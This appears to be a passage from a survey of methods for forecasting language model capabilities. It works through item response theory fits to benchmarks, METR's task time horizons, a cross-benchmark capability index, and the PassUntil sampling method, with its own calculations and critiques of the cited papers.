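Suppose earlier tests of other models show that a benchmark has 100 easy items with difficulty −1 and discrimination 1, and some hard items with difficulty 3. A developer's model trained with 10^21 FLOPs solves 50 of the easy items, so its ability is −1. A model trained with 10^22 FLOPs solves 73, so σ(*θ* + 1) = 0.73 and its ability is about 0. If ability keeps rising by one unit per tenfold increase in compute, the developer can predict success on the hard items without testing any of its own models on them.

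| Training compute (FLOPs) | Ability | Hard items, *a* = 1 | Hard items, *a* = 2 | Hard items, *a* = 2, guessing floor of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0 | 4.7% | 0.25% | 25.2% |
| 10^23 | 1 | 12% | 1.8% | 26.3% |
| 10^24 | 2 | 27% | 12% | 34% |
| 10^25 | 3 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |

The last column would look like an emergent ability even though ability itself rises at a constant rate, which is why the approach is attractive for forecasting jumps. But the example has far too little data. With two models and 100 easy items each, the extrapolated ability at 10^25 FLOPs has a standard error of about 1.1, so even with *a* = 1 the true rate could easily be 25% or 75%.

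### How the models are fitted

The data form a table with one row per language model and one column per item. Each cell holds a grade *y*ₘᵢ, which is 1 or 0. The usual fit assumes that, given a model's ability, its answers to different items are independent, and it looks for the abilities and item parameters that maximize the log-likelihood

$$\sum_m\sum_i \big[y_{mi}\log p_{mi} + (1-y_{mi})\log(1-p_{mi})\big].$$

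With 100 models and 1,000 items, the Rasch model estimates 1,100 numbers from 100,000 grades. The scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore choose a zero point, for example by setting the average ability to 0.

This step, called *calibration*, produces the item parameters. To measure a new model, an evaluator keeps those parameters fixed and estimates only the model's ability. In the two-parameter model, the maximum-likelihood estimate satisfies

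$$\sum_i a_i y_i = \sum_i a_i\, p_i(\theta).$$

If all items have the same discrimination, a model's ability estimate depends only on how many items it answers correctly. Otherwise, it also depends on which items those are. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, points out that two models with equal accuracy can therefore receive different ability estimates.

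The precision of the estimate depends on each item's *Fisher information*. For the two- and three-parameter models, respectively, it is

$$I_i = a_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i), \qquad I_i = \frac{a_i^2\,(p_i-c_i)^2(1-p_i)}{(1-c_i)^2\,p_i}.$$

The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information from the items. If guessing never gives the right answer, an item is most informative when its difficulty matches the model's ability.

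To estimate a model's ability with a standard error of 0.3, an evaluator needs about 44 well-matched items with discrimination 1 if guessing is impossible, and 74 if a guess has a 25% chance of being right. If the items are four units too hard for the model, those numbers rise to about 630 and 12,000. A model at chance on every item could have almost any low ability, and its answers don't contain enough information for an item response model to narrow the range. The approach helps only if the benchmark also has items easy enough for the small models.

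### Adding training compute

*Item Response Scaling Laws* joins ability to compute with a straight line, *θ* = *u* + *v* log₁₀ *C*. Substituting this into the two-parameter model gives each item the success curve

$$p_i(C) = \sigma\!\left(a_i v\left[\log_{10} C - \frac{b_i-u}{v}\right]\right),$$

and the benchmark score is the mean of these curves. They are the same logistic curves as in the earlier examples of mixed benchmarks, except that calibration now supplies each item's midpoint and slope. A new training recipe needs only two numbers of its own, *u* and *v*.

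The straight line is an empirical regularity that doesn't always hold. An earlier draft of *Item Response Scaling Laws* estimated ability from right and wrong answers at up to 359 checkpoints of 13 models. Ability was less noisy than accuracy on a random subset of the items, but it jumped where accuracy on the full benchmark jumped and was just as hard to predict. This isn't surprising, because ability on a fixed set of items in the Rasch model is only a rescaled accuracy. The published version reports a linear trend on all ten of its benchmarks, even for ability estimated from binary grades. The results may differ because the published version used different models and scored full answer texts, which small models handle better than answer letters.

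The researchers developed *Beta-IRT* to get more information from each answer. It replaces the grade with a probability *P*ₘᵢ, which for multiple choice is the probability of the correct answer's text, adjusted for its length. The fit treats *P*ₘᵢ as a draw from a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1. The distribution's mean is the *p*ₘᵢ of the item response model, and a precision parameter *φ* controls the spread. In the usual form, the variance is *p*ₘᵢ(1 − *p*ₘᵢ)/(1 + *φ*).

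Probabilities carry much more information than grades. In the Rasch model, the log odds of *P*ₘᵢ equal *θ*ₘ − *b*ᵢ, so if the probabilities were exact, one model's results would be enough to rank all the items by difficulty and measure the distances between them. In simulations with 100 items, Beta-IRT recovered the Rasch difficulties almost perfectly from two simulated models, while the version based on grades needed at least 64 models. For the two-parameter model, the typical error of Beta-IRT stayed below 0.7, which is large for difficulties with a standard deviation of 1.

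These simulations favored the method because the researchers generated the probabilities from the same model they then fitted, with an error of only 0.01. By comparison, Haupt and colleagues found that the probability of a correct answer to the median item varied by 0.078 between training seeds. Real items also depart from the assumed curve, and researchers cannot detect this with only two language models.

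### Ranking training data for a larger model

The main experiment used the 25 data mixtures of Magnusson and colleagues, with models of 4 million to 1 billion parameters. It covered 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 items from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers calibrated the items on five randomly chosen mixtures. For the other 20, they estimated each checkpoint's ability from 50 items per benchmark, fitted the line on smaller models, and extrapolated to 1 billion parameters. They repeated this for five random choices of calibration mixtures.

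Like Magnusson and colleagues, they measured success by the share of pairs of mixtures ranked correctly at 1 billion parameters, called *decision accuracy*. The comparison included two-step fits through loss, ending in either accuracy or the average probability of the correct answer, and item response models fitted to grades or probabilities. The paper plots decision accuracy as larger models enter the fit, and describes the results this way:

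| Benchmarks | Decision accuracy of Beta-IRT |
|---|---|
| ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, MMLU | Equal to the two-step fit to probabilities, better than the other methods |
| CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SocialIQA | Better than all the other methods |
| BoolQ, HellaSwag, WinoGrande | No predictive trend |

The researchers attribute the three failures to items that are too similar, which they argue provide little information for telling models apart. The standard deviations of the estimated difficulties and discriminations were 0.19 and 0.14 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions; 0.29 and 0.30 on HellaSwag; and 0.55 and 0.61 on ARC Challenge.

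The low information on BoolQ and HellaSwag must come from low discrimination or from difficulties far from the models' abilities. The items' uniformity can't fully explain it, because by the formula for Fisher information, 50 identical items with high discrimination and a difficulty near the models' abilities would make an excellent test. The paper also calls HellaSwag extremely noisy, but Heineman and colleagues measured a high signal-to-noise ratio on it, at least for models trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs. The method may be partly at fault, for instance because it uses the probability of the correct text without comparing it with the probabilities of the wrong answers.

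### What the experiment forecasts

The experiment is a fair backtest of the extrapolation of ability, because the 20 test mixtures played no part in calibration and the line for each came from smaller models. But the Beta version extrapolates an average probability, and the researchers checked only whether it ranked the mixtures correctly by accuracy. A high decision accuracy therefore doesn't show that the method can predict an accuracy score or an emergence threshold.

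The item difficulties are estimated from calibration models rather than forecast. The paper mentions no limit on the size of these models, so the five calibration mixtures apparently included models with 1 billion parameters, the same size as the targets. This is realistic for a developer comparing datasets at a familiar scale, but a developer training the largest model so far has no calibration data at the target size. A stricter backtest would estimate the difficulties without any models of the target size, which would show how much the forecasts depend on those models.

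The method reduces the number of test questions, but a developer still has to train the small models, so the benefit is also narrower than some descriptions suggest. Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026), an article from the university institute that helped fund the work, says that the method reduces training demands and needs as few as 50 questions, a cut of more than 99%. Fifty items on each of ten benchmarks make 500 of the 37,682, a cut of 98.7% for each new checkpoint. The calibration models also have to answer every item. If the mixtures had equal numbers of checkpoints, the experiment as a whole used about 21% of all possible responses. Later users could reuse the calibration, and their reduction would then approach 98.7%.

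### From easy items to hard ones

A second experiment tests whether ability measured on easy items predicts success on hard ones, the assumption that matters most for emergence. The researchers split each benchmark into an easy and a hard part, estimated each checkpoint's ability from the easy part, and combined it with the hard items' calibrated parameters to predict performance on the hard part. On OpenBookQA, the predicted curve for the hard part followed the true one closely. Ability estimated from ARC Easy also predicted the curve on ARC Challenge.

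This is a prediction across items at the same checkpoint, rather than across compute. The new model's answers to the hard items were hidden, but the calibration models had already answered those items. A forecast of emergence would have to predict across both items and compute, with the hard items calibrated only on models below the threshold.

The paper also cites a 0.99 correlation between models' abilities on ARC Easy and ARC Challenge as evidence that the two tests measure the same thing. Most of that correlation probably comes from scale, since any two skills that improve from 4 million to 1 billion parameters will be strongly correlated over that range. Comparing abilities among models of the same size would be a better check.

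The earlier draft reports a similar experiment with 13 models and 13 benchmarks. The item response forecast had a lower error on the hard items than a conventional scaling law did. But the researchers fitted the conventional law to the easy items and applied it unchanged to the hard ones, so it predicted the same accuracy on both. Subtracting the average accuracy gap between easy and hard items in the calibration data from its predictions would have made a fairer baseline.

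### Items that no calibration model has solved

If every calibration model fails an item, the likelihood keeps increasing as the item's estimated difficulty increases, so there is no finite best estimate. A *prior*, an assumption made before seeing any answers about which difficulties are plausible, makes the estimate finite but also largely determines it.

For example, let 50 models of ability 0 all fail an item with discrimination 1. With a normal prior centered on 0, the most probable difficulty *b* satisfies

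$$\frac{b}{s^2} = \frac{50}{1+e^{b}},$$

where *s* is the prior's standard deviation. The solution is 2.8 for *s* = 1 and 4.6 for *s* = 3. If ability rises by one unit per tenfold increase in compute, these two priors put the item's midpoint at levels of compute that differ by a factor of almost 60. The answers are the same in both cases, and more failures from equally weak models would do little to settle the matter.

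Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) face the same limit in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. Their fit gives all unsolved items effectively the same maximum difficulty, so it can't distinguish an item that the next model will solve from one that models will keep failing for years. They recommend refitting regularly with results from new models, which helps evaluators but not forecasters, who need difficulty estimates before those results exist.

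Another option is to estimate an item's difficulty without any answers to it. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) trains a model to predict difficulty from an item's content. For unsolved items, however, this model would have to extrapolate beyond the difficulties in its training data.

Beta-IRT avoids the infinite estimates on multiple-choice items because even a model that picks the wrong option assigns some probability to the right one. This works only if the probabilities are large enough to model. In the earlier draft, the probability of the correct answer among all possible continuations was usable on MMLU but too small on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. Forecasting the correct answer's probability is also not enough to predict when it will exceed the probability of each wrong option.

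### Less noise during training

Hofmann and colleagues used item response models in *Fluid Benchmarking* to reduce noise rather than to forecast. After every answer, the method updates its estimate of the checkpoint's ability and picks the item that is most informative at that estimate, as measured by Fisher information. Weak checkpoints therefore get mostly easy items, and the items get harder as estimated ability rises.

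They fitted two-parameter models to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, leaving out the six models they wanted to test and close relatives of those models. They then followed the six through training, with 61 to 94 checkpoints each. To measure noise, they added up the absolute changes in score between neighboring checkpoints and divided by the net change over the whole run:

$$TV = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}|x_{t+1}-x_t|}{|x_n-x_1|}.$$

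Here *x*ₜ is the score at checkpoint *t* and *n* is the number of checkpoints. A curve that only rises has a value just above 1. The table gives the averages over models and benchmarks.

| Items per benchmark | Accuracy, random items | Ability, random items | Ability, adaptive items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

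Converting accuracy to ability helps with few items but not with 500, while choosing items adaptively helps at every size. The noise measure divides by the net change, so a scale that stretches the range a model passes through can look less noisy without being more precise. This could affect the comparison between accuracy and ability, but not the comparison between the two ability columns, which use the same scale, so the gain from adaptive selection looks real.

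This qualifies the criticism by Madaan and colleagues, who found that small subsets chosen with item response models were noisy. Hofmann and colleagues confirm that finding for fixed subsets. One set of 100 items scored 30.5 on the noise measure, worse than randomly chosen items. Their results suggest that the noise came from giving every model the same few items.

Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabeled items, an average of 0.01 per 100 MMLU items compared with 0.75 for random selection, because mislabeled items tend to have low discrimination. On HellaSwag, ability kept rising through the last 30% of one model's training, while accuracy on randomly selected items showed no consistent improvement.

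A smoother curve should make a trend easier to fit, but Hofmann and colleagues didn't extrapolate any of these curves to larger models. The method is also likely to be less useful when accuracy is near chance, since their two-parameter model doesn't account for correct guesses.

### Curves that can only rise

In the two-parameter model, the slope of an item's curve is

$$\frac{dp_i}{d\theta} = a_i\,p_i(1-p_i),$$

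which is positive whenever *a*ᵢ is. If ability rises with compute, success on every item must rise too. The model therefore can't represent the U-shaped and inverted-U curves of Wu and Lo.

Suppose an item has success rates of 40%, 15% and 40% at three equally spaced abilities. The best logistic fit has a slope of zero and predicts 31.7% at every ability, including at the next scale, where the true rate might be 70%. Allowing negative discrimination would let the curve fall, but it still couldn't fall and then rise. A guessing floor doesn't help either, because it only raises the curve's lower limit.

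Adding a second ability doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the log odds of success are *a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ − *b*, where one ability helps with the item and the other makes a distractor more tempting. If both abilities are linear in log compute, so is their weighted sum, and the item's curve can only rise or only fall. A U shape requires at least one ability to grow at a changing rate. That fits the S-curve that Zhang and colleagues found for sensitivity to negation. But a forecaster would have to predict when the second ability takes off, which is the original problem again. (Hofmann and colleagues tried models with several abilities and found that they worked worse for their purpose.)

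The assumption that accuracy on every item rises with ability looks reasonable for MATH but not for GPQA, judging by how many declining items Hu and colleagues found on each. It also brings noise reduction into conflict with the idea behind Slice-and-Sandwich. A fit restricted to positive discrimination gives low discrimination values to items on which better models do worse, so an adaptive test avoids them. Some of those items are faulty, but if Wu and Lo are right, others contain early signs of a jump in performance.

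### Models with the same ability and different strengths

A single ability also implies that a model with higher ability has a higher chance of success on every item. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyzed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 BIG-Bench Hard items and showed that this assumption can fail badly.

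On a task about who is lying, one model got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 items with the answer "No" wrong. Another model did the opposite. The first model probably answered "Yes" every time, and the second "No". Their accuracies were 49% and 51%, so a Rasch model would give them nearly the same ability and predict nearly the same success rate for both models on each item.

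Luo and colleagues use a *latent space item response model*, which places every language model at a point *z*ₘ on a map and every item at a point *w*ᵢ. The log odds of a correct answer are

$$\theta_m - b_i - \lVert z_m - w_i\rVert,$$

so a model does better on items that are close to it. They tested whether these distances improve predictions by hiding about a tenth of the answers of 100 models. Even after allowing for each model's tendencies on each task and correct answer, adding the distances reduced the log loss on the hidden answers from 0.354 to 0.332. The gain is consistent but modest, and it concerns missing answers from known models, not the scores of larger ones.

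The distances partly relax the assumption that an item's curve always rises. If a growing model's ability changes linearly with log compute and its point moves along a straight line, its distance from an item can shrink and then grow, but not the reverse. The item's curve can therefore rise and then fall, but not fall and then rise. This is an inference from the formula, since Luo and colleagues did not link the map to compute.

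Models in one scaling ladder share a training recipe and probably differ less in their strengths than models on a public leaderboard. But small models that score near chance are the most likely to favor one answer option, and their estimated ability may then depend on how often that option is correct.

### Do item parameters carry over?

A forecaster who reuses item difficulties from earlier tests assumes that they still apply under the new conditions. Translation is a demanding test of this assumption because it changes the wording but not the question. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 language models on arithmetic problems in 11 languages and MMLU questions in seven, and fitted all three item response models separately in each language.

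Kendall's *W* measures agreement between languages and is 1 if every language ranks the items identically and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On the arithmetic problems, *W* was 0.53 for difficulty in the two-parameter model but only 0.19 for discrimination. Refitting on separate halves of the language models gave similar parameters within each language, so estimation noise doesn't explain the gap.

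After adjustment for how hard each language was overall, the difficulty of 48% of the arithmetic items and 32% of the MMLU items differed significantly from English. The arithmetic items shifted by 1.14 units on average. If ability rises by one unit per tenfold increase in compute, that shift changes the compute at an item's midpoint by a factor of 14. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel in a benchmark average, but not in the forecast for a single item.

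More flexible item response models also fitted the data better but were not always more useful. Dhar and colleagues kept the half of the items that were most informative under each model, then checked whether scores on these items ranked unfamiliar language models in the same order as the full test. On MMLU, within one language, the median rank correlation was 1.00 for the one-parameter model, 0.83 for the two-parameter model and 0.69 for the three-parameter model, compared with about 0.7 for randomly chosen items. The extra parameters may therefore make item selection worse, even where guessing is a real concern.

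The number of calibration models matters as well. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated answers under 18,000 conditions, using item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks. They compared four ways of fitting item response models, including a type of neural network that Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, had applied to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that scale better could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few language models or when their abilities were not normally distributed. Because the simulated answers came from item response models, any misfit in real data would add to these problems.

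A scaling ladder is a small and unusual set of models. Calibrating item difficulties on a public leaderboard uses more models, but the resulting difficulties may not apply to the developer's own test setup. The earlier draft of *Item Response Scaling Laws* compared difficulties from a leaderboard with difficulties from repeated sampling on six benchmarks. The two sets agreed well on three benchmarks and poorly on the other three.

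## Difficulty measured in human time or across whole benchmarks

When every language model fails an item, an item response model can't give it a finite difficulty without outside assumptions. But people can do many such tasks, and the time they need could be used as the measure of difficulty instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has used human time this way since 2025. Two other methods also apply beyond a single benchmark. One infers human time from language models' results, and the other treats each benchmark as a single item.

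### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. AI agents, which are language models with tools for acting on a computer, then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, the researchers fitted

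$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big),$$

where *t* is the average time (a geometric mean) of the people who succeeded and *β* is the slope. The agent's *50% time horizon*, *h*, is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. This is an item response curve with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty, so a task has a place on the scale before any model attempts it.

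The horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for its o3 (April 2025). Over that period, the horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizon grew at nearly the same rate but was four to six times shorter.

An agent's 50% horizon *h* and slope *β* are enough to predict its success on longer tasks, because its odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h*/*t*)^*β*. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, which is five times shorter. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so *β* = ln 4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.86. For an 8-hour task, the odds are (2/8)^0.86 ≈ 0.30, which is a success rate of 23%. If the horizon doubles every 207 days and the slope stays the same, the leading agent two years later has a 50% horizon of 23 hours.

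| Task length for a person | Success now | Success two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% | 97% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 89% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 71% |
| 40 hours | 7% | 38% |
| 167 hours | 2% | 15% |

On a benchmark of 40-hour tasks, this steady trend would look like an ability emerging. The low figures depend on the slope. The 7% would become 5% if the 80% horizon were four times shorter than the 50% horizon instead of five, and 9% if it were six times shorter.

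### How the 2025 forecast has fared

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to a horizon of 167 hours, about one month of full-time work. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, but they noted that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would bring the date forward to 2027 or late 2026.

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, and the time horizon's doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. By May, its tasks were too short for the best models, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person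 about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

These figures allow a rough check of a true forecast. Starting from o3's 110 minutes, a doubling time of 207 days gives a horizon of about 13 hours by November 2026. The 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured for models from 2024 gives 31 hours. A work week is about 40 hours, so the recent trend was more accurate and the long-run trend was too slow, though the change of tasks makes the comparison inexact. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours around mid-2027, two years before the central estimate.

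### Human time inferred from model results

Timing people is expensive, and most benchmarks have no human times. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimate these times from language models' results. They fitted a single two-parameter item response model to METR's 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, with results for about half of the possible combinations of model and task. On METR's tasks, they then fitted a straight line between estimated difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The line explained 81% of the variance, and each additional unit of difficulty multiplied human time by 2.26. The same line converts difficulties on the other benchmarks into hours.

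Two of those benchmarks have human times. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, has four categories of human time, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. The predicted times rose across the categories and agreed with them better than estimates by two language models did. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the first human solver's time, but *R*² was only 0.45, which suggests that the tasks covered a fairly narrow range of times.

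For the forecast, Liu and colleagues took the most able model in each two-month period and converted its ability into a time horizon. The horizon doubled about every 6 months and reached roughly two hours for the best models of late 2025. They present this as independent support for METR's trend, but METR's human times set the scale. The support is still partly independent, because the newest models in the fit had no results on METR's tasks and their abilities were estimated from other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues published no backtest of the trend.

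### A benchmark as a single item

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, need neither human times nor answers to single questions. They treat a whole benchmark as one item and model its average score as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where *C*ₘ is the capability of language model *m*, *D*_b the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α*_b its slope. A benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty has a shallow slope. They fitted this to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Overlapping results link the benchmarks, so the scale can compare an old model with a new one even if they share no test.

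The capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. In a backtest, Ho and colleagues fitted the trend to models released before September 2024, and it slightly underestimated capability over the following year. They chose that date as a hard case because models that reason at length before answering became common soon after.

Their forecast for October 2028 is a capability of about 4.4, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5 in August 2025. To express this in human time, they fitted a line between capability and METR's horizons (*R*² = 0.85), which gives

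$$h = \exp(3.69\,C - 4.58) \text{ minutes}.$$

Ho and colleagues report a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives 17 weeks only if capability is 4.5 and a week is 168 hours, so the figure would be about 70 in 40-hour weeks. The horizon is very sensitive to small changes in capability. When Ho and colleagues included the sparse data from before 2023, the trend slowed to 0.42 units a year and the capability forecast fell to 3.8, which makes the horizon 13 times shorter.

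Extending the 0.55-unit trend from GPT-5 to November 2026 gives a horizon of about 41 hours, close to the reported work week. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, and the formula comes from much shorter horizons.

### Dates instead of compute

All three methods extrapolate along release dates rather than training compute. A year of progress includes larger training runs and better training methods, so these forecasts depend on the combined pace continuing. They can help estimate when some company will have a model that can do a task, but not how much compute a particular developer's model would need.

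Ho and colleagues estimate how capability rises with compute, though they use the estimate to measure progress in training methods. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, capability rose by an average of 0.39 units for each tenfold increase in compute (0.168 per unit of the natural logarithm). Under their formula for converting capability to time horizon, ten times the compute would make the horizon about four times longer. The estimates for individual families give factors from 2.8 to 5.5. These calculations assume that the formula holds for models trained with the same recipe.

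The pace of progress can change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside evaluation summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. If the leading models as a group had doubled their pace in October 2025, Ho and colleagues' formula would give a horizon of around 400 hours by November 2026, ten times the reported one. Either the speedup was narrower than that or the formula no longer holds.

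### Tasks that no model solves

| | Kwa and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | One task | One task | One benchmark |
| Source of difficulty | Human completion time | Successes and failures of language models | Average scores of language models |
| Extrapolated by date | Time horizon | Ability, converted to a time horizon | Capability |
| Can it date success on unsolved tasks? | Yes, if the task has a human time | Only by using a human time | Not reliably, if every score is near zero |

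Only METR's method gives an unsolved task a difficulty that doesn't depend on models' failures. Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved because the difficulty estimates for those tasks would be unreliable. A forecaster could use Liu and colleagues' line in reverse to convert a task's human time into a difficulty, but the forecast would then depend on human time, as METR's does.

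Ho and colleagues have the same problem with whole benchmarks. They think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models score well. At the current trend, an overestimate of 0.5 units would make the forecast date 11 months too late.

### Tasks of equal length

Human completion time predicts when models will be able to do a typical task of that length, but a single task can be far from typical. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is therefore mostly an average over easy and hard tasks, and a forecaster who knows only that a task takes humans two hours can't tell whether it is easy or hard for the model.

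The slopes show the same thing. In Liu and colleagues' fit, METR's tasks have an average discrimination of 3.92. At that value, a model with a 50% chance of success on one task has an 80% chance on a task whose *estimated* time is only 1.3 times shorter. With measured human time, the second task has to be four to six times shorter. Part of the difference comes from scoring, since Liu and colleagues counted repeated attempts as a single success if at least half worked. Much of the rest probably comes from tasks that take people equally long but differ in difficulty for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that some tasks, such as simple spatial reasoning, are quick for people but hard for AI, while others are the reverse.

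Forecasts also depend on whose time the researchers measure. On a small set of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. With a doubling time of 207 days, using one group's times instead of the other's would move a forecast by 1.3 to 2.4 years.

### Long tasks and other fields

Few tasks in the older sets take people longer than a day, which makes long horizons hard to measure. With the slope from the earlier example, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 8-hour tasks, and one with an 80-hour horizon would succeed on 88%. With 20 such tasks, the standard error is about 9 points, so the test can barely distinguish the two agents.

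Longer tasks help only if difficulty keeps rising linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 METR tasks and 26 models by fitting a curve instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose close to linearly with log time elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On all 12 of their measures, the curve predicted success on held-out tasks better than a straight line did. They see no reason why tasks longer than the current ones must follow the straight line, and another flat or steep stretch would shift the forecast dates for all longer horizons.

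In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for equal improvements. A forecast of when models will pass a fixed point needs a trend that stays straight on the chosen scale, even if its units aren't equal. A trend that is straight on one scale can bend on another, so the choice of scale affects the predicted date.

Both the horizon and its growth rate vary by field. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, half of what they found on their own tasks for models from 2024, though the human time estimates for easy issues were probably too low. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found little relation between human time and AI success on video understanding. Slopes also vary: Liu and colleagues found an average discrimination of 1.10 on GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations,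 compared with 3.92 on METR's tasks, so success on GDPval should rise much more gradually as models improve.

Open-ended work may need a separate forecast. In the November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two that lead the capability index built on Ho and colleagues' method, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

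## Very low success rates and the heavy tail of hard items

An ordinary test scores an item 0 whether the model would solve it once in 10,000 attempts or never. An evaluator can tell such items apart by using human completion time, or by letting the model attempt each one thousands of times and counting the successes. If pass rates rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 across a series of small models, a forecaster can see an ability growing while ordinary accuracy is still about zero.

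### Sampling until an answer is correct

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* built a forecasting method on this idea in 2023, called *PassUntil*. The evaluator samples answers to an item until *r* of them are correct, records the number of attempts *K*, and estimates the pass rate as

$$\hat p = \frac{r}{K}.$$

The resolution is unlimited in theory because the evaluator can always keep sampling, but the researchers set *r* to 1 or 2 and capped sampling at 10,000 attempts on HumanEval and 100,000 on their other tasks. An item with a pass rate of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of remaining unsolved after 100,000 attempts.

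The estimate *r*/*K* has maximum likelihood, but it is biased upward when *r* is small, since an early lucky success gives a very high value. With *r* = 1, its average is *p* ln(1/*p*)/(1 − *p*), which is 4.7% for a true pass rate of 1%. With *r* = 2 the average is still 1.9%. Averaging over items doesn't remove this bias, but using (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1) with *r* = 2 would. (The pass rates that the paper lists for two HumanEval items are all multiples of 1/1,600. There, at least, the researchers seem to have used a fixed number of attempts, which avoids the problem.)

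To extrapolate, they assume that one answer dominates and that the loss on each of its tokens falls toward zero as the same power of model size *N*. The pass rate is then

$$p(N) = \exp\left(-cN^{-\alpha}\right),$$

so log(−log *p*) is a straight line in log *N*. OpenAI's forecasts for groups of programming problems used the same form. PassUntil's developers fitted it in two ways, once to the average pass rate of a whole test and once to every item separately, adding up the items' forecasts at the end.

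For items with too few successes to fit individually, the researchers used the loss on a reference answer. They estimated how loss relates to pass rate on the easier items, extrapolated each hard item's loss to the larger model, and converted it into a pass rate. This gives a forecast even for an item that no small model has solved, provided the relation found on easy items also holds for hard ones. The relation is loose, since two items with the same loss can have quite different pass rates.

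### The forecast for a 2.4-billion-parameter model

The researchers trained two series of seven models, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. The models in each series ranged from 36 million to 2.45 billion parameters. The researchers used the six smaller models in each series to predict the performance of the largest. They tested the models on HumanEval, on Date Understanding, a set of questions about calendar dates, and on Emoji Movie, where the model names a film from a string of emoji.

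| Test | Actual pass rate | Fit to the average | Fits to single items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

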